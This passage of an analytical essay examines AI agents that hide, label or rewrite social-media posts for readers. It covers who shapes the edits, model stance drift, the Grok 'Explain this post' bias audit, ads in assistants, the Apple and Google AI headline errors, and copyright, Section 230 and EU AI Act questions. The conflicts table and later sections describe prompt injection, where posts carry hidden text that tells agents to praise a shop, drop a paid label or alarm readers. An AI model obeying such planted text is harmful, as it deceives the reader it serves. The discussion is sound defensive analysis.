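The wrong impression left by removal is also easier to correct than one left by rewriting. The agent can add a line that says "34 posts hidden for insults, 30 of them against the closure", and the reader can work out the true balance without seeing the insults. The agent needs a stance classifier to produce those counts, and the classifier will make some mistakes, but a wrong count doesn't attribute to anyone a statement they didn't make. To make a similar correction after rewriting, the agent would have to identify the six posts that changed sides, and if it could do that, it would not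 have shown them.

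## Whose preferences govern the edits

A good rewrite makes the changes the reader asked for and no others, but the reader is not the only person whose instructions reach the agent. The language model behind the agent works from one long text, which typically contains the provider's standing instructions, the rules somebody saved when setting up the filter, the reader's latest request and the post itself. Anyone who wrote part of that text can affect the edit, and so can the model's training.

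Seven influences can therefore shape an edit:

- The *reader now*, who clicks, scrolls and types requests.
- The *reader on reflection*, who is the same person after thinking it over. What this person would want is the reader's reflective preference.
- *Whoever set up the filter*, if that was someone else, such as a parent or an employer.
- The *provider*, who writes the standing instructions.
- The *platform*, which chooses the posts that reach the agent and may try to keep the agent out.
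- The *model's leanings*, which come from its training and cause the stance drift described earlier.
- An *author who plants instructions*, by putting text in a post that is meant for agents and not for people. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Any two of these can conflict, as the following examples show.

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Reader now, reader on reflection | At midnight the reader asks for the angriest posts about the clinic, and regrets it in the morning. |
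| Reader now, parent or employer | A teenager wants to read about contraception, which a parent's filter removes. |
| Reader now, provider | The reader wants to see a slur exactly as written, but the provider's instructions forbid it. |
| Reader now, platform | The reader wants only the date of the vote, but the platform earns more if the reader keeps scrolling. |
| Reader now, model's leanings | The reader asks for a blunt translation and gets a polite one. |
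| Reader now, planted instructions | The reader wants a fair summary of a review, but hidden text tells agents to praise the restaurant. |
| Reader on reflection, parent or employer | An employee would want to know about complaints against the firm, but the firm's filter softens them. |
| Reader on reflection, provider | The reader would rather use the assistant less, but the provider earns money from ads in it. |
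| Reader on reflection, platform | The reader would prefer one digest a week, but the platform profits from daily visits. |
| Reader on reflection, model's leanings | The reader wants to weigh both sides of gun control, but the model's edits favor one. |
| Reader on reflection, planted instructions | The reader is trying to save money, but a shop's newsletter tells agents to mark its sale as urgent. |
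| Parent or employer, provider | An employer wants no mention of a rival's product, but the rival advertises with the provider. |
| Parent or employer, platform | A parent wants a child's feed to stop after 20 posts, but the platform's feed never ends. |
| Parent or employer, model's leanings | A parent wants a child to read a wartime speech at full strength, but the model tones it down. |
| Parent or employer, planted instructions | A parent's filter removes gambling, but a betting site's post tells agents to treat it as sports news. |
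| Provider, platform | The provider's agent leaves out the ads that pay for the platform. |
| Provider, model's leanings | The provider tells the model to preserve every post's stance, but some posts change sides anyway. |
| Provider, planted instructions | The provider tells the model to ignore instructions inside posts, but an author words one so that it gets through. |
| Platform, model's leanings | The platform profits from lively arguments, but the model makes every reply agreeable. |
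| Platform, planted instructions | The platform labels a post as paid, but text in the post tells agents to drop the label. |
| Model's leanings, planted instructions | The model tends to calm posts down, but hidden text tells it to make this one alarming. |

The agent should never follow an instruction planted in a post, because the reader never agreed to let authors direct the agent. The other conflicts are harder to settle, including the one between what the reader wants now and what they would want on reflection.

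### What the reader would want on reflection

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that agents built on language models could serve people's reflective preferences better than today's feeds do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's feeds infer what people want mainly from what they do, such as clicking, pausing and replying.
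2. Behavior shows *revealed* preferences, meaning what people pick from whatever happens to be in front of them. *Considered* preferences are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more to choose from and could resist temptation.
3. The two often differ. Many people complain about the anger in online discussion and still engage with posts that provoke outrage.
4. A language model can take a goal that the reader states in words, ask questions about it and judge each item against it.
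5. An agent built this way could therefore serve considered preferences.

The agent would keep a written profile of the reader's preferences and a record of what it had recently shown. The reader could ask why an item had appeared and correct the profile if the answer revealed a mistake. Lazar and colleagues compare this to bringing in a human assistant, who can follow a direct instruction immediately. By contrast, one person whom Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed for DIY-MOD said that TikTok's "show me less" option tended to bring her more of the same.

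Lazar and colleagues list four research hurdles and think that none of them looks prohibitive:

- *Finding candidates without centralized data.* The agent needs items to choose from, and a single index of everything would recreate the concentration of power that they want to escape. They suggest that small local models could draw up a rough shortlist for stronger models to refine.
- *Computational efficiency.* Companies have spent two decades making conventional recommenders cheap to run. Language models cost more, but the cost is falling.
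- *Modeling preferences robustly.* Language models had not yet shown that they could track one person's values reliably over a long period. Early results were encouraging, since profiles written in ordinary language predicted people's choices about as well as a standard statistical method.
- *Prompt injection.* No language model is immune to it, and a hijacked agent would hold a detailed description of its user. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo".

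They were writing about agents that recommend items, not agents that rewrite them. A filter that edits only what a platform delivers doesn't have to find candidates, and Bouncer already runs a language model over people's feeds, so the cost seems manageable. But prompt injection is a worse problem for agents that rewrite. Planted text can make a ranking agent place a post too high or too low, but it might make an agent that rewrites a batch of posts together change what other people appear to have said.

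The last step in the argument is the weakest, because a stated preference isn't necessarily a considered one. A reader who has just lost an argument and types "hide everyone who supports the closure" has stated a goal clearly, but may have given it no more thought than they would give a click. No one can observe what the reader would choose with full information and perfect self-control, so a provider could describe almost any edit as what the reader would really want. Lazar and colleagues also see room for "value-aligned nudging" toward goals such as a healthier public debate, but a reader who asked only for fewer insults may not have agreed to that.

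Considered preferences aren't always better than momentary ones, either. The interviewee with the centipede phobia decided what to look at according to her "risk tolerance level for the day". If she asks for more protection on a bad morning, she knows how much she can tolerate that day, which she didn't know when she wrote the rule.

A reasonable compromise is to apply the reader's standing rule by default, allow exceptions for single posts, and change the rule only when the reader separately asks. DIY-MOD works much like this, since people can click through to an original without switching off the filter. One participant liked that it kept the material out of sight during casual scrolling "without completely blocking access". Another was glad that it sometimes missed things, because total control didn't seem psychologically healthy to them.

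Lazar and colleagues admit that people prefer feeds that need no effort, and that only a small minority use the controls platforms already offer. Most readers will probably keep an agent's default settings, so whoever writes the defaults will decide most of the edits.

### Filters that someone else wrote

DIY-MOD can export filters as a file, so readers who don't want to write their own can import someone else's. For example, a member of a support group who has refined a filter for pictures of food could share it with the group.

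Rashed and Jahanbakhsh asked participants in their first study about sharing filters. Participants liked the idea, but only among people they trusted. One was excited about giving her filters to a parent who had the same phobia. Several mentioned protecting children or helping relatives who were less comfortable with technology. One feared that with wider sharing, "people would judge me based on what filters I set", and another considered the filters too personal to share at all. A third wanted to share some with a particular community and keep the rest private.

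Participants also asked to be able to export filters one at a time, with a signature showing who made them. Exporting them separately makes sense because a list of filters can amount to a medical history. A signature is also sensible because a filter is a set of instructions to a model, and someone who imports a long one without reading it may get rules they never wanted.

These answers came mostly from people who pictured themselves giving a filter, and the person who receives it may see things differently. The parent with the phobia who installs the filter from her daughter knows what it does and can remove it. A child, an employee or a confused grandfather may not know there is a filter. The subject being filtered also matters. A daughter who sets up her father's laptop to blur needles spares him distress, but if she has it soften every post by the party he votes against, she is managing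 his opinions, even if she means well.

When one person sets up a filter for another, rewriting calls for more caution than hiding. Parents have always kept some books out of the house, and a child who notices a gap can ask about it. A child who reads a rewritten article sees no gap to ask about, and may repeat at school something the journalist never wrote. Someone filtering for another person should therefore hide or cover material, with a note that even a young child can understand, such as "Mum's filter hid this", and rewrite only if that person has agreed to it.

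### Agents for users and agents for platforms

A provider has more power than a parent, because it can change the instructions of millions of agents at once. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, classify intermediaries by three things:

- whether the intermediary represents one party, as a lawyer should, or goes between two, as a matchmaker does;
- whose interests it advances;
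- how far it determines what the parties can do with each other.

By these measures, today's platforms are self-serving go-betweens that largely set the terms. eBay, for example, blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details, which would let them deal with each other directly.

A *platform agent* is an AI agent that a platform company, or a company that hopes to become one, controls and designs to serve its own interests. An *agent advocate* represents its user and has no competing obligations. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a scale. Bouncer and DIY-MOD are close to the advocate end. Google's AI headlines in Discover are near the platform end, because no reader had asked for them.

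Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because platform companies already have the users, the data and large investments to recover. They also think an agent that browses for people will control both which information it selects and how it presents it. They call this "pervasive editorializing" and expect it to change what users believe and want. To encourage advocates instead, they propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for agents, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents.

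They raise serious objections to their own proposal. Platform agents may be more convenient. Nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal to its user. And a company that starts out serving its users' interests has the same profit motive as any other, and may later stop serving them.

The last objection mostly doesn't apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because a company can't alter a copy that runs on the reader's own machine. But open models can still have leanings. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models, eight of them open, and all nine pushed people's posts in particular directions. An honest developer may also depend on someone else's model. DIY-MOD serves its users but relies heavily on OpenAI's and Google's models, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh note that those models' biases and safety filters can affect the results.

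### Advertising in assistants

Kapoor and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT had ads. OpenAI began testing them on February 9, 2026, with adults in the United States who used the Free plan or Go, a low-cost subscription. Annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

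Google seems to be heading the same way. It has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, Horne (2026) found that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build Gemini app ads that draw on several messages in a chat. Google later made the job title less explicit, but the listing still described the advertising work.

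When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it promised that ads would not influence answers and would be labeled and kept visually separate. It also promised that advertisers would never see anyone's chats and that ads would not be allowed near sensitive topics such as health or politics. The same promises appear in *ChatGPT లో ప్రకటనలను పరీక్షించడం* (OpenAI, 2026), the Telugu edition of the announcement. OpenAI chooses ads according to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and past responses to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user intends over several turns and runs the auctions for ad space.

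A summary of the morning's local posts is an answer, so the first promise should cover it. The original rules should also keep ads away from a summary of the clinic dispute, because the dispute concerns health and politics. But readers can't easily check whether a company keeps such promises. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users can trust a model's answers if its maker trains it to earn advertising revenue, and how ChatGPT could recognize every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. This is an argument from incentives, not evidence that an ad has changed an answer. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures show what users believe about the answers, not whether the answers changed.

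ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans had no ads when the test began, and people on the Free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. But the provider still has advertisers as customers, even when a user sees no ads.

Two newer products go further than labeled ads beside an answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an agent that a business sponsors. In the scheme of Kapoor and colleagues, this agent would represent one party, the business rather than the user. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI can also now change advertisers' headlines and translate their text to make ads more relevant. A leading provider of assistants can therefore already rewrite text for commercial purposes, though only text that advertisers have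 submitted.

### How one guideline tilted Grok

A provider's wishes can enter an edit through money, but a sentence in the standing instructions can also be enough. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed this when they audited "Explain this post", a feature of X that uses the company's AI model, Grok, to give readers background on someone else's post. The feature counts as labeling because it adds context without rewriting the post.

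X had published the instructions that it gives Grok for this task, which made a careful test possible:

1. The researchers took 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account.
2. They sent each post to Grok five times with X's own instructions. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, which made 78 × 5 × 3 = 1,170 claims.
3. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.
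4. They repeated the test four times, leaving out a different one of X's four guidelines each time.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers define the *support bias* as

P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

The measure of how often Grok backed each side would be 0 if it backed both equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38, meaning that Grok backed the pro-choice posts less often. A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted each side was 0.04, meaning that it also contradicted the pro-choice posts more often.

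Most of this imbalance came from one guideline, which told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unashamed of an unpopular opinion). Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. The posts were the same in both cases, so this change can't be explained by pro-life posts containing claims that were easier to support.

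The test covered one topic and a small number of posts, and it relied on a model to classify the claims. It is instructive because the guideline doesn't mention abortion. Whoever wrote the guideline may have had no view on the subject, or may never have considered how the guideline would apply to it. A provider can unintentionally bias what readers learn about an issue, and asking the provider about its intentions wouldn't reveal the bias.

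Standing instructions can also bias rewrites. In their experiment on polishing people's posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues also put different ideological viewpoints at the start of the models' instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the models' shift in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. Those models were editing for writers, but the provider of a reader's agent also writes standing instructions and could use them to steer its edits in the same way.

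### Does rewriting give outsiders more room than ranking?

An outsider who can influence an agent's rewrites can change the wording of any sentence, while influence over a ranking only changes where posts appear. If a neighbor recommends "a walk by the river", an agent whose provider has a shoe company as a customer could change this to "a walk by the river in good running shoes", creating an endorsement that reordering posts could not.

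In one respect the claim that rewriting gives outsiders more room is simply true. An agent that may rewrite can normally hide and rank as well, so whatever an outsider could achieve through ranking is still possible and more besides. How much is gained depends on the feed. Let s₁, …, sₙ be how strongly each post favors closing the clinic, from 0 to 1. If the agent only selects, the average of the posts it shows must satisfy

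min(sᵢ) ≤ average shown ≤ max(sᵢ)

If every resident opposes the closure, an agent that only selects posts cannot make the town look supportive, but one that rewrites them could. When opinion is divided, this limit on selection hardly matters. Suppose 60 of 100 posts oppose the closure, 40 support it, and the reader looks at only the first 20. A dishonest ranking could fill all 20 places with supporters or with opponents. Rewriting therefore adds very little for someone who wants to distort the reader's picture of a divided town. It adds much more for someone who wants to change what one resident seems to think, or to insert something that nobody said.

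A defender of rewriting can also point out that platforms have skewed rankings for commercial reasons for years. Kapoor and colleagues cite investigations of platforms that favored their own products and those of vendors who bought advertisements. Feeds that rank by predicted reactions also serve a commercial end, and one of DIY-MOD's interviewees said of social media that "it thrives off of people being upset". Refusing all rewriting would therefore not keep commercial interests out of a reader's feed.

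That is a good reason to distrust rankings, but it doesn't make rewriting safer, since a biased provider could do both. Rewriting does leave better evidence, because anyone who has both the original and the altered post can show that an agent put the running shoes into the neighbor's post. A feed has no original order to compare it with except newest first, and a provider can always say that a suspicious ranking reflects relevance.

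Readers can know that an agent edited a post without knowing what led to the edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to a single guideline only because X had published all four. A provider that wants readers to trust its agent with other people's words should also publish the agent's standing instructions and any changes to them. Readers who can't find those instructions would do better to let the agent hide and rank posts but not rewrite them, because a biased ranking at least leaves each neighbor's words unchanged.

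## The author's claim to be shown unaltered, and the law

Readers choose their agents, but the neighbor whose post an agent hides or rewrites has agreed to nothing. An author in that position might claim any of three things:

- *To be heard.* People who come across the post should learn what the author has to say.
- *Not to be misquoted.* Nobody should attribute to the author words or opinions that the author never expressed.
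- *To keep a work whole.* A piece should appear complete and in the form the author gave it, or not at all.

Hiding a whole post affects only the author's claim to be heard, which is weak against a private reader. The resident is free to write about the clinic, but her neighbors don't owe her their attention, and a filter that hides her post has much the same effect as a neighbor scrolling past it. Ranking the post lower has a milder effect. A label adds someone else's remark without changing what she wrote.

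Rewriting can affect all three. The version of the clinic post that ended "Whatever your view, come at 6 and make yourself heard" puts an invitation under the resident's name that she didn't write, breaks up her text, and conceals her opposition from the reader while still showing her name. Hiding the post would be better for her, because a neighbor who never sees it won't be misled into thinking she is neutral.

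But a good rewrite can help an author reach readers whose filters would otherwise hide the post. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest that some authors might welcome edits that keep their posts in front of people who would otherwise avoid them, while others might feel the edits distort their voice. They didn't ask any authors, and they leave the question to future research. Authors' preferences probably depend on the kind of writing. The resident mostly wants people to turn up on Tuesday and may not mind a rewrite, while a poet might rather lose a reader than have the lines reworded.

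### The reader's claim

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, includes the sentence "People must be able to change web pages according to their needs" in its *Ethical Web Principles*. The 2021 version had an even broader heading for this principle, "People should be able to render web content as they want". The current version also ranks benefits to users above benefits to content providers. In December 2024 the document became the first "W3C Statement", meaning W3C has formally reviewed and endorsed it, though it isn't a technical standard.

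W3C's examples are narrower than the principle's wording, which seems to permit any edit. The examples are style sheets, assistive browser extensions, and blockers of unwanted content or scripts, none of which needs to attribute new words to an author. Another principle in the same document calls for technologies that let people verify information and that counter attempts to mislead, "deliberate or inadvertent". A rewrite that readers mistake for the original works against this. W3C expects its principles to conflict and asks developers to balance them. On that basis, the document clearly supports hiding content, but supports rewriting it only if readers can tell whose words they are reading.

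Rashed and Jahanbakhsh draw on legal scholars who argue for a freedom to listen and a right not to be forced to listen. They conclude that authors have a right to express themselves and viewers have a right to shape how they experience that expression. This is a good reason to let a reader refuse an insult, but a weaker reason to let an agent give the reader a false belief about the author. The resident has no complaint against a neighbor who skims her post and misunderstands it, but she may have one against software that shows a different opinion under her name.

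### Does a private rewrite misquote anyone?

One could argue that an agent doesn't misquote an author by rewriting their text for a user, because misquoting somebody means misreporting them to an audience, and the only audience here is the person who asked for the changes. People have long asked friends to read an upsetting letter and pass on the gist. If the friend says "He wants his ladder back" and the letter was ruder, that isn't a misquotation, since the listener knows the friend is paraphrasing.

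Suppose instead that the friend retypes the letter in politer words, copies the signature and hands it over. That is a misquotation even if only one person ever reads it, though a larger audience would make it more damaging. Whether a rewrite misquotes the author depends on whether the new words appear as the author's own, whether they change the meaning, and whether the reader believes the author wrote them. A reader who asked for a calmer feed a month ago may have forgotten the filter by the time a particular post appears, and so may think the author wrote the new words.

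In the American defamation case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had invented quotations and attributed them to him. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words counts as knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. A statement counts as published once it reaches even one person other than its subject, but that person has to take it seriously. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

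Neither case involved a reader's agent, so applying them to one is an inference. A rewrite that made the resident seem to support the closure would misquote her, but she would probably lose a defamation suit, because supporting a clinic's closure isn't normally disgraceful. A rewrite that made her seem to confess to a crime would be much riskier for the provider.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

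The best-known dispute of this kind began in December 2024, when Apple brought AI summaries of notifications to iPhones in the United Kingdom. The feature combined several alerts from one app into a single line. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, one summary under the BBC's name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. In November the feature had turned a *New York Times* report on an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

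A small model on each phone apparently wrote these summaries, according to a blog post of 14 December (Willison, 2024). Technically, then, each was a private rewrite, made on the reader's own device by a feature the reader could turn off. The BBC still complained, saying that its audience has to be able to trust anything "published in our name". The objection was reasonable, because readers had asked for shorter alerts, not different news, and only a small icon distinguished Apple's words from the BBC's. When one company's software runs on millions of phones, the same mistake can also reach many people without anyone publishing it in the ordinary sense.

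Apple didn't respond until January 2025, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer. Critics said this wasn't enough, and errors continued, including one in a summary of *Washington Post* alerts. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put its summaries for other apps in italics. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organization, wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that neither language models nor newsrooms can meet.

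News summaries returned in test versions of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users could now choose them by category, and MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) noted that the summaries would appear in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the red warning that came with the news option: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

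These changes mostly address attribution. The summaries may also have become more accurate, but the evidence is thin. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, the writer says he used to see about one wrong summary a week across all apps and couldn't recall any since the feature returned. He also found no reports of new controversies in the first month. The warning leaves readers to check the summary themselves, but they would have to open the article to do so and would lose the time the summary saved. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the warning was still there in August 2026, when Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers to license news for its assistant, Siri. A license would at least give publishers a chance to bargain over how Apple presents their work.

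### Headlines that publishers didn't write

Google has gone further by using AI to rewrite headlines in Discover. In January 2026, after the experiment that produced "BG3 players exploit children", it announced that the feature was permanent and said it "performs well for user satisfaction". When a 9to5Google article advised readers not to expect faster charging from a more powerful wireless charger, Google gave it the headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false. The notice that AI wrote the headline was hidden behind a "See more" button.

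CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) gives a worse example, in which Google put "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite. Google says such lines are titles for trending topics, but they look like headlines and often lead to a single story. Tobitt's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (2026) reports that by June Google also seemed to be grouping publishers' related stories under a prominent AI summary. User satisfaction is a poor defense of these practices, because readers can be satisfied with a false headline when they don't know it is false.

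In March 2026 Google also tested AI headlines in its main search results. The Verge had reported in a headline that an AI tool advertised for "cheating on everything" hadn't helped its reviewer cheat on anything. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) describes how Google cut the headline to little more than the tool's slogan, which made a bad review look like an advertisement. Nearly every remaining word was The Verge's own. Google told CJR that this was a small experiment, that it had no plans to roll the feature out, and that it had generated titles automatically for many years.

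In July 2026, Techdirt reported that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The AI had apparently confused them with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The court reasoned that Google is directly liable for an overview because it is Google's own content, whereas a list of search results points to other people's statements. Google was challenging the decision by mid-June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

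The injunction concerned false claims about the two publishers as businesses, not altered versions of their articles. If other courts adopt its reasoning, a provider whose agent rewrites posts would be legally responsible for the new sentences as its own statements. This is an inference from one preliminary ruling, but that responsibility would give providers a strong reason to hide posts rather than rewrite them.

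### Skipping a scene and replacing it

American law has a detailed rule about altering other people's work for private use, but it covers only films. In the early 2000s, several companies sold or rented Hollywood films with the sex, swearing and violence removed. They bought an original disc for each edited one, copied the film, cut it, and burned the result onto a new disc. One of them, Clean Flicks of Colorado, sued Steven Soderbergh and other directors in 2002 to establish that this was legal. The studios joined the case on the directors' side.

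While it was pending, Congress passed the Family Movie Act of 2005, which protects a different technique. Under section 110(11) of the Copyright Act, a household may make "limited portions" of a film's sound or picture "imperceptible" while watching at home, and a company may supply the software for it. Three conditions apply:

1. The film must come from an authorized copy.
2. A member of the household must direct the edits.
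3. The software must not create a fixed copy of the altered film.

The statute's exemption does not cover adding sound or images "over or in place of existing content", so it protects a program that mutes a swear word but not one that dubs in a milder word. This is close to the distinction between removing and rewriting, but read literally, the exclusion also applies to a solid rectangle over part of the picture, like those DIY-MOD puts on photographs, even though that isn't a rewrite.

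The studios won *Clean Flicks v. Soderbergh* in 2006. The judge held that the companies selling edited films had infringed by copying whole films and distributing the copies, that this wasn't fair use, and that copyright protects a creator's work "in the form in which it was created". He also held that the edited films weren't derivative works, since cutting scenes hadn't transformed them. ClearPlay, whose software skipped and muted parts of a disc during playback, was also in the litigation until the new Act ended the dispute over its method.

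VidAngel tried to do the same thing by streaming. It bought discs, broke their encryption, stored the films on its servers and streamed them without the scenes each customer had chosen to avoid. A customer nominally bought a disc for $20 and could sell it back the next day for $19. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the Family Movie Act didn't apply because the streams came from VidAngel's own unauthorized copies rather than the discs. It also rejected the fair use defense, observing that "Star Wars is still Star Wars, even without Princess Leia's bikini scene". In 2019 a jury awarded Disney and Warner Bros. $62.4 million, which a later settlement reduced to $9.9 million.

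Trademark law is relevant because a cut film still carries the studio's logo and the director's name. In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the comedy group Monty Python objected when ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute broadcast of their programs. An appeals court ordered the network not to rebroadcast the edited versions while the case continued, partly because a badly cut program under the group's name could misrepresent their work. Cuts alone can therefore violate an author's claim to keep a work whole.

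The Family Movie Act deals with this risk through a notice. Household members who skip or mute scenes aren't liable under federal trademark law. The software's maker has the same protection if the software gives "a clear and conspicuous notice" at the start of each showing that the film differs from what its director or copyright holder intended. Congress set this condition even though the viewers had chosen the edits themselves.

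### From films to posts

The Act does not cover posts, articles or emails. It also does not forbid what it excludes, because it provides that the exemption implies no further rights for copyright owners. An agent that rewrites text therefore has to rely on general copyright law.

The most useful precedent is *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), which concerned the Game Genie, a device that plugged into a Nintendo console and let players change a game, for example by giving a character extra lives. An appeals court held that the altered display wasn't an infringing derivative work because it had no concrete or permanent form. It added that playing an altered game at home would be fair use anyway. By analogy, an agent that rewords a post in the reader's browser and saves nothing has a good defense. A provider that stores rewritten articles and sends them to many readers looks more like VidAngel. No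 case cited here settles either point, and a language model adds far more new material than the Game Genie did.

Many countries also give authors a "moral right" to object to mutilation of their work, which American law grants only for certain works of visual art. Under the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, authors can object to deletions as well as additions, but not to translations. For text, the right applies when somebody publishes the altered version commercially, performs it in public or communicates it to the public. A rewrite that appears only on one reader's screen probably doesn't infringe the right, though it is arguable whether the same is true for a provider that sends out millions of rewrites.

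Even software that only removes content can face a copyright claim in Europe. The German publisher Axel Springer has argued that the ad blocker Adblock Plus unlawfully changes the code of its web pages in the reader's browser. A lower court rejected this argument, but in July 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back for reconsideration. If Axel Springer's theory prevailed, filters that hide text would be at as much legal risk as filters that replace it, because both change the page in the browser.

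### Section 230 and tools for readers

In the United States, providers of online tools rely heavily on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It has one provision for passing on other people's content and another for screening it.

- Subsection (c)(1) says that a service isn't the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the resident's post libels the mayor, an agent that displays it unchanged isn't liable for the libel.
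- Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects anyone who gives others "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material.

The screening provision almost exactly fits a filter that hides posts. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), an appeals court applied it to security software that blocked another company's programs. But in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that the provision doesn't protect a company that calls a competitor's software "objectionable" in order to block it. This suggests that a provider that hid posts praising rival products would have a weak claim to protection.

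A rewrite fits neither provision well. It doesn't restrict access to a post in the ordinary sense, since it puts something else in the post's place. And the law withholds immunity from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information at issue, which seems to include a provider whose model wrote the replacement.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the appeals court explained that a website operator who corrects a user's spelling, removes obscenities or trims a message keeps immunity if the edits have nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. But an operator who removes the word "not" from a statement that a named person "did not steal the artwork" has helped to create a libel and loses immunity. An agent that deletes the "not" from a neighbor's reply makes the same kind of edit, while one that removes only swear words has a much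 stronger claim to immunity.

A defender of rewriting can point to Section 230's definitions, which cover software that can "digest" or "translate" content. That wording shows Congress had more than blocking in mind. But meeting the definition only makes a provider eligible for immunity, and the information must still come from someone else. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content and so falls outside the protection. His remark isn't a ruling, and how Section 230 applies to an AI paraphrase remains unsettled.

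Immunity is clearer for tools that hide content, but it may not be enough to get one built. Louis Barclay, a developer in Britain, made an extension called Unfollow Everything, which emptied a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. Meta, Facebook's owner, threatened legal action in 2021 and banned him from its platforms. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to build a second version. In May 2024 he sued Meta with the help of the Knight First Amendment Institute and asked a federal court to declare that subsection (c)(2)(B) protected him.

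In November 2024 the court dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* because Zuckerman hadn't built the extension yet. The judge didn't rule on Section 230, and Zuckerman was free to sue again once he had built it. So a platform can still threaten a developer over a filter that changes nobody's words, and the developer has to take the risk of building it before a court will decide who is right.

### What European law requires for altered text

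The European Union's AI Act regulates altered content mainly by requiring disclosure. Most of Article 50 began to apply in August 2026. Two of its duties could affect a reader's agent.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments gave systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. An agent that fixes typing errors is probably exempt. One that turns "heartless idiot" into "I think closing it would be a serious mistake" probably isn't, though that is an inference and the line between the two isn't sharp. Even when output is marked, the reader can't see a mark that only software can detect.

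Article 50(4) requires visible disclosure, but the duty is much narrower for text than for pictures and sound. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must say that the content is artificial. For text, the duty applies only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Google's headlines in Discover might count as text published to inform the public. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the duty mostly won't apply to platforms, except where they can be seen as informing the public themselves.

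The text rule doesn't seem to cover a reader's own agent. The rule requires "deployers" to disclose, but the Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, and a rewrite on one person's screen isn't published. A provider that runs the agent as a service might count as a deployer, but the rule would apply only if it were publishing to the public. These are inferences from the Act's wording. If they are right, Article 50 doesn't give the resident a right to know that a neighbor's agent changed her post, or the neighbor a right to a visible notice.

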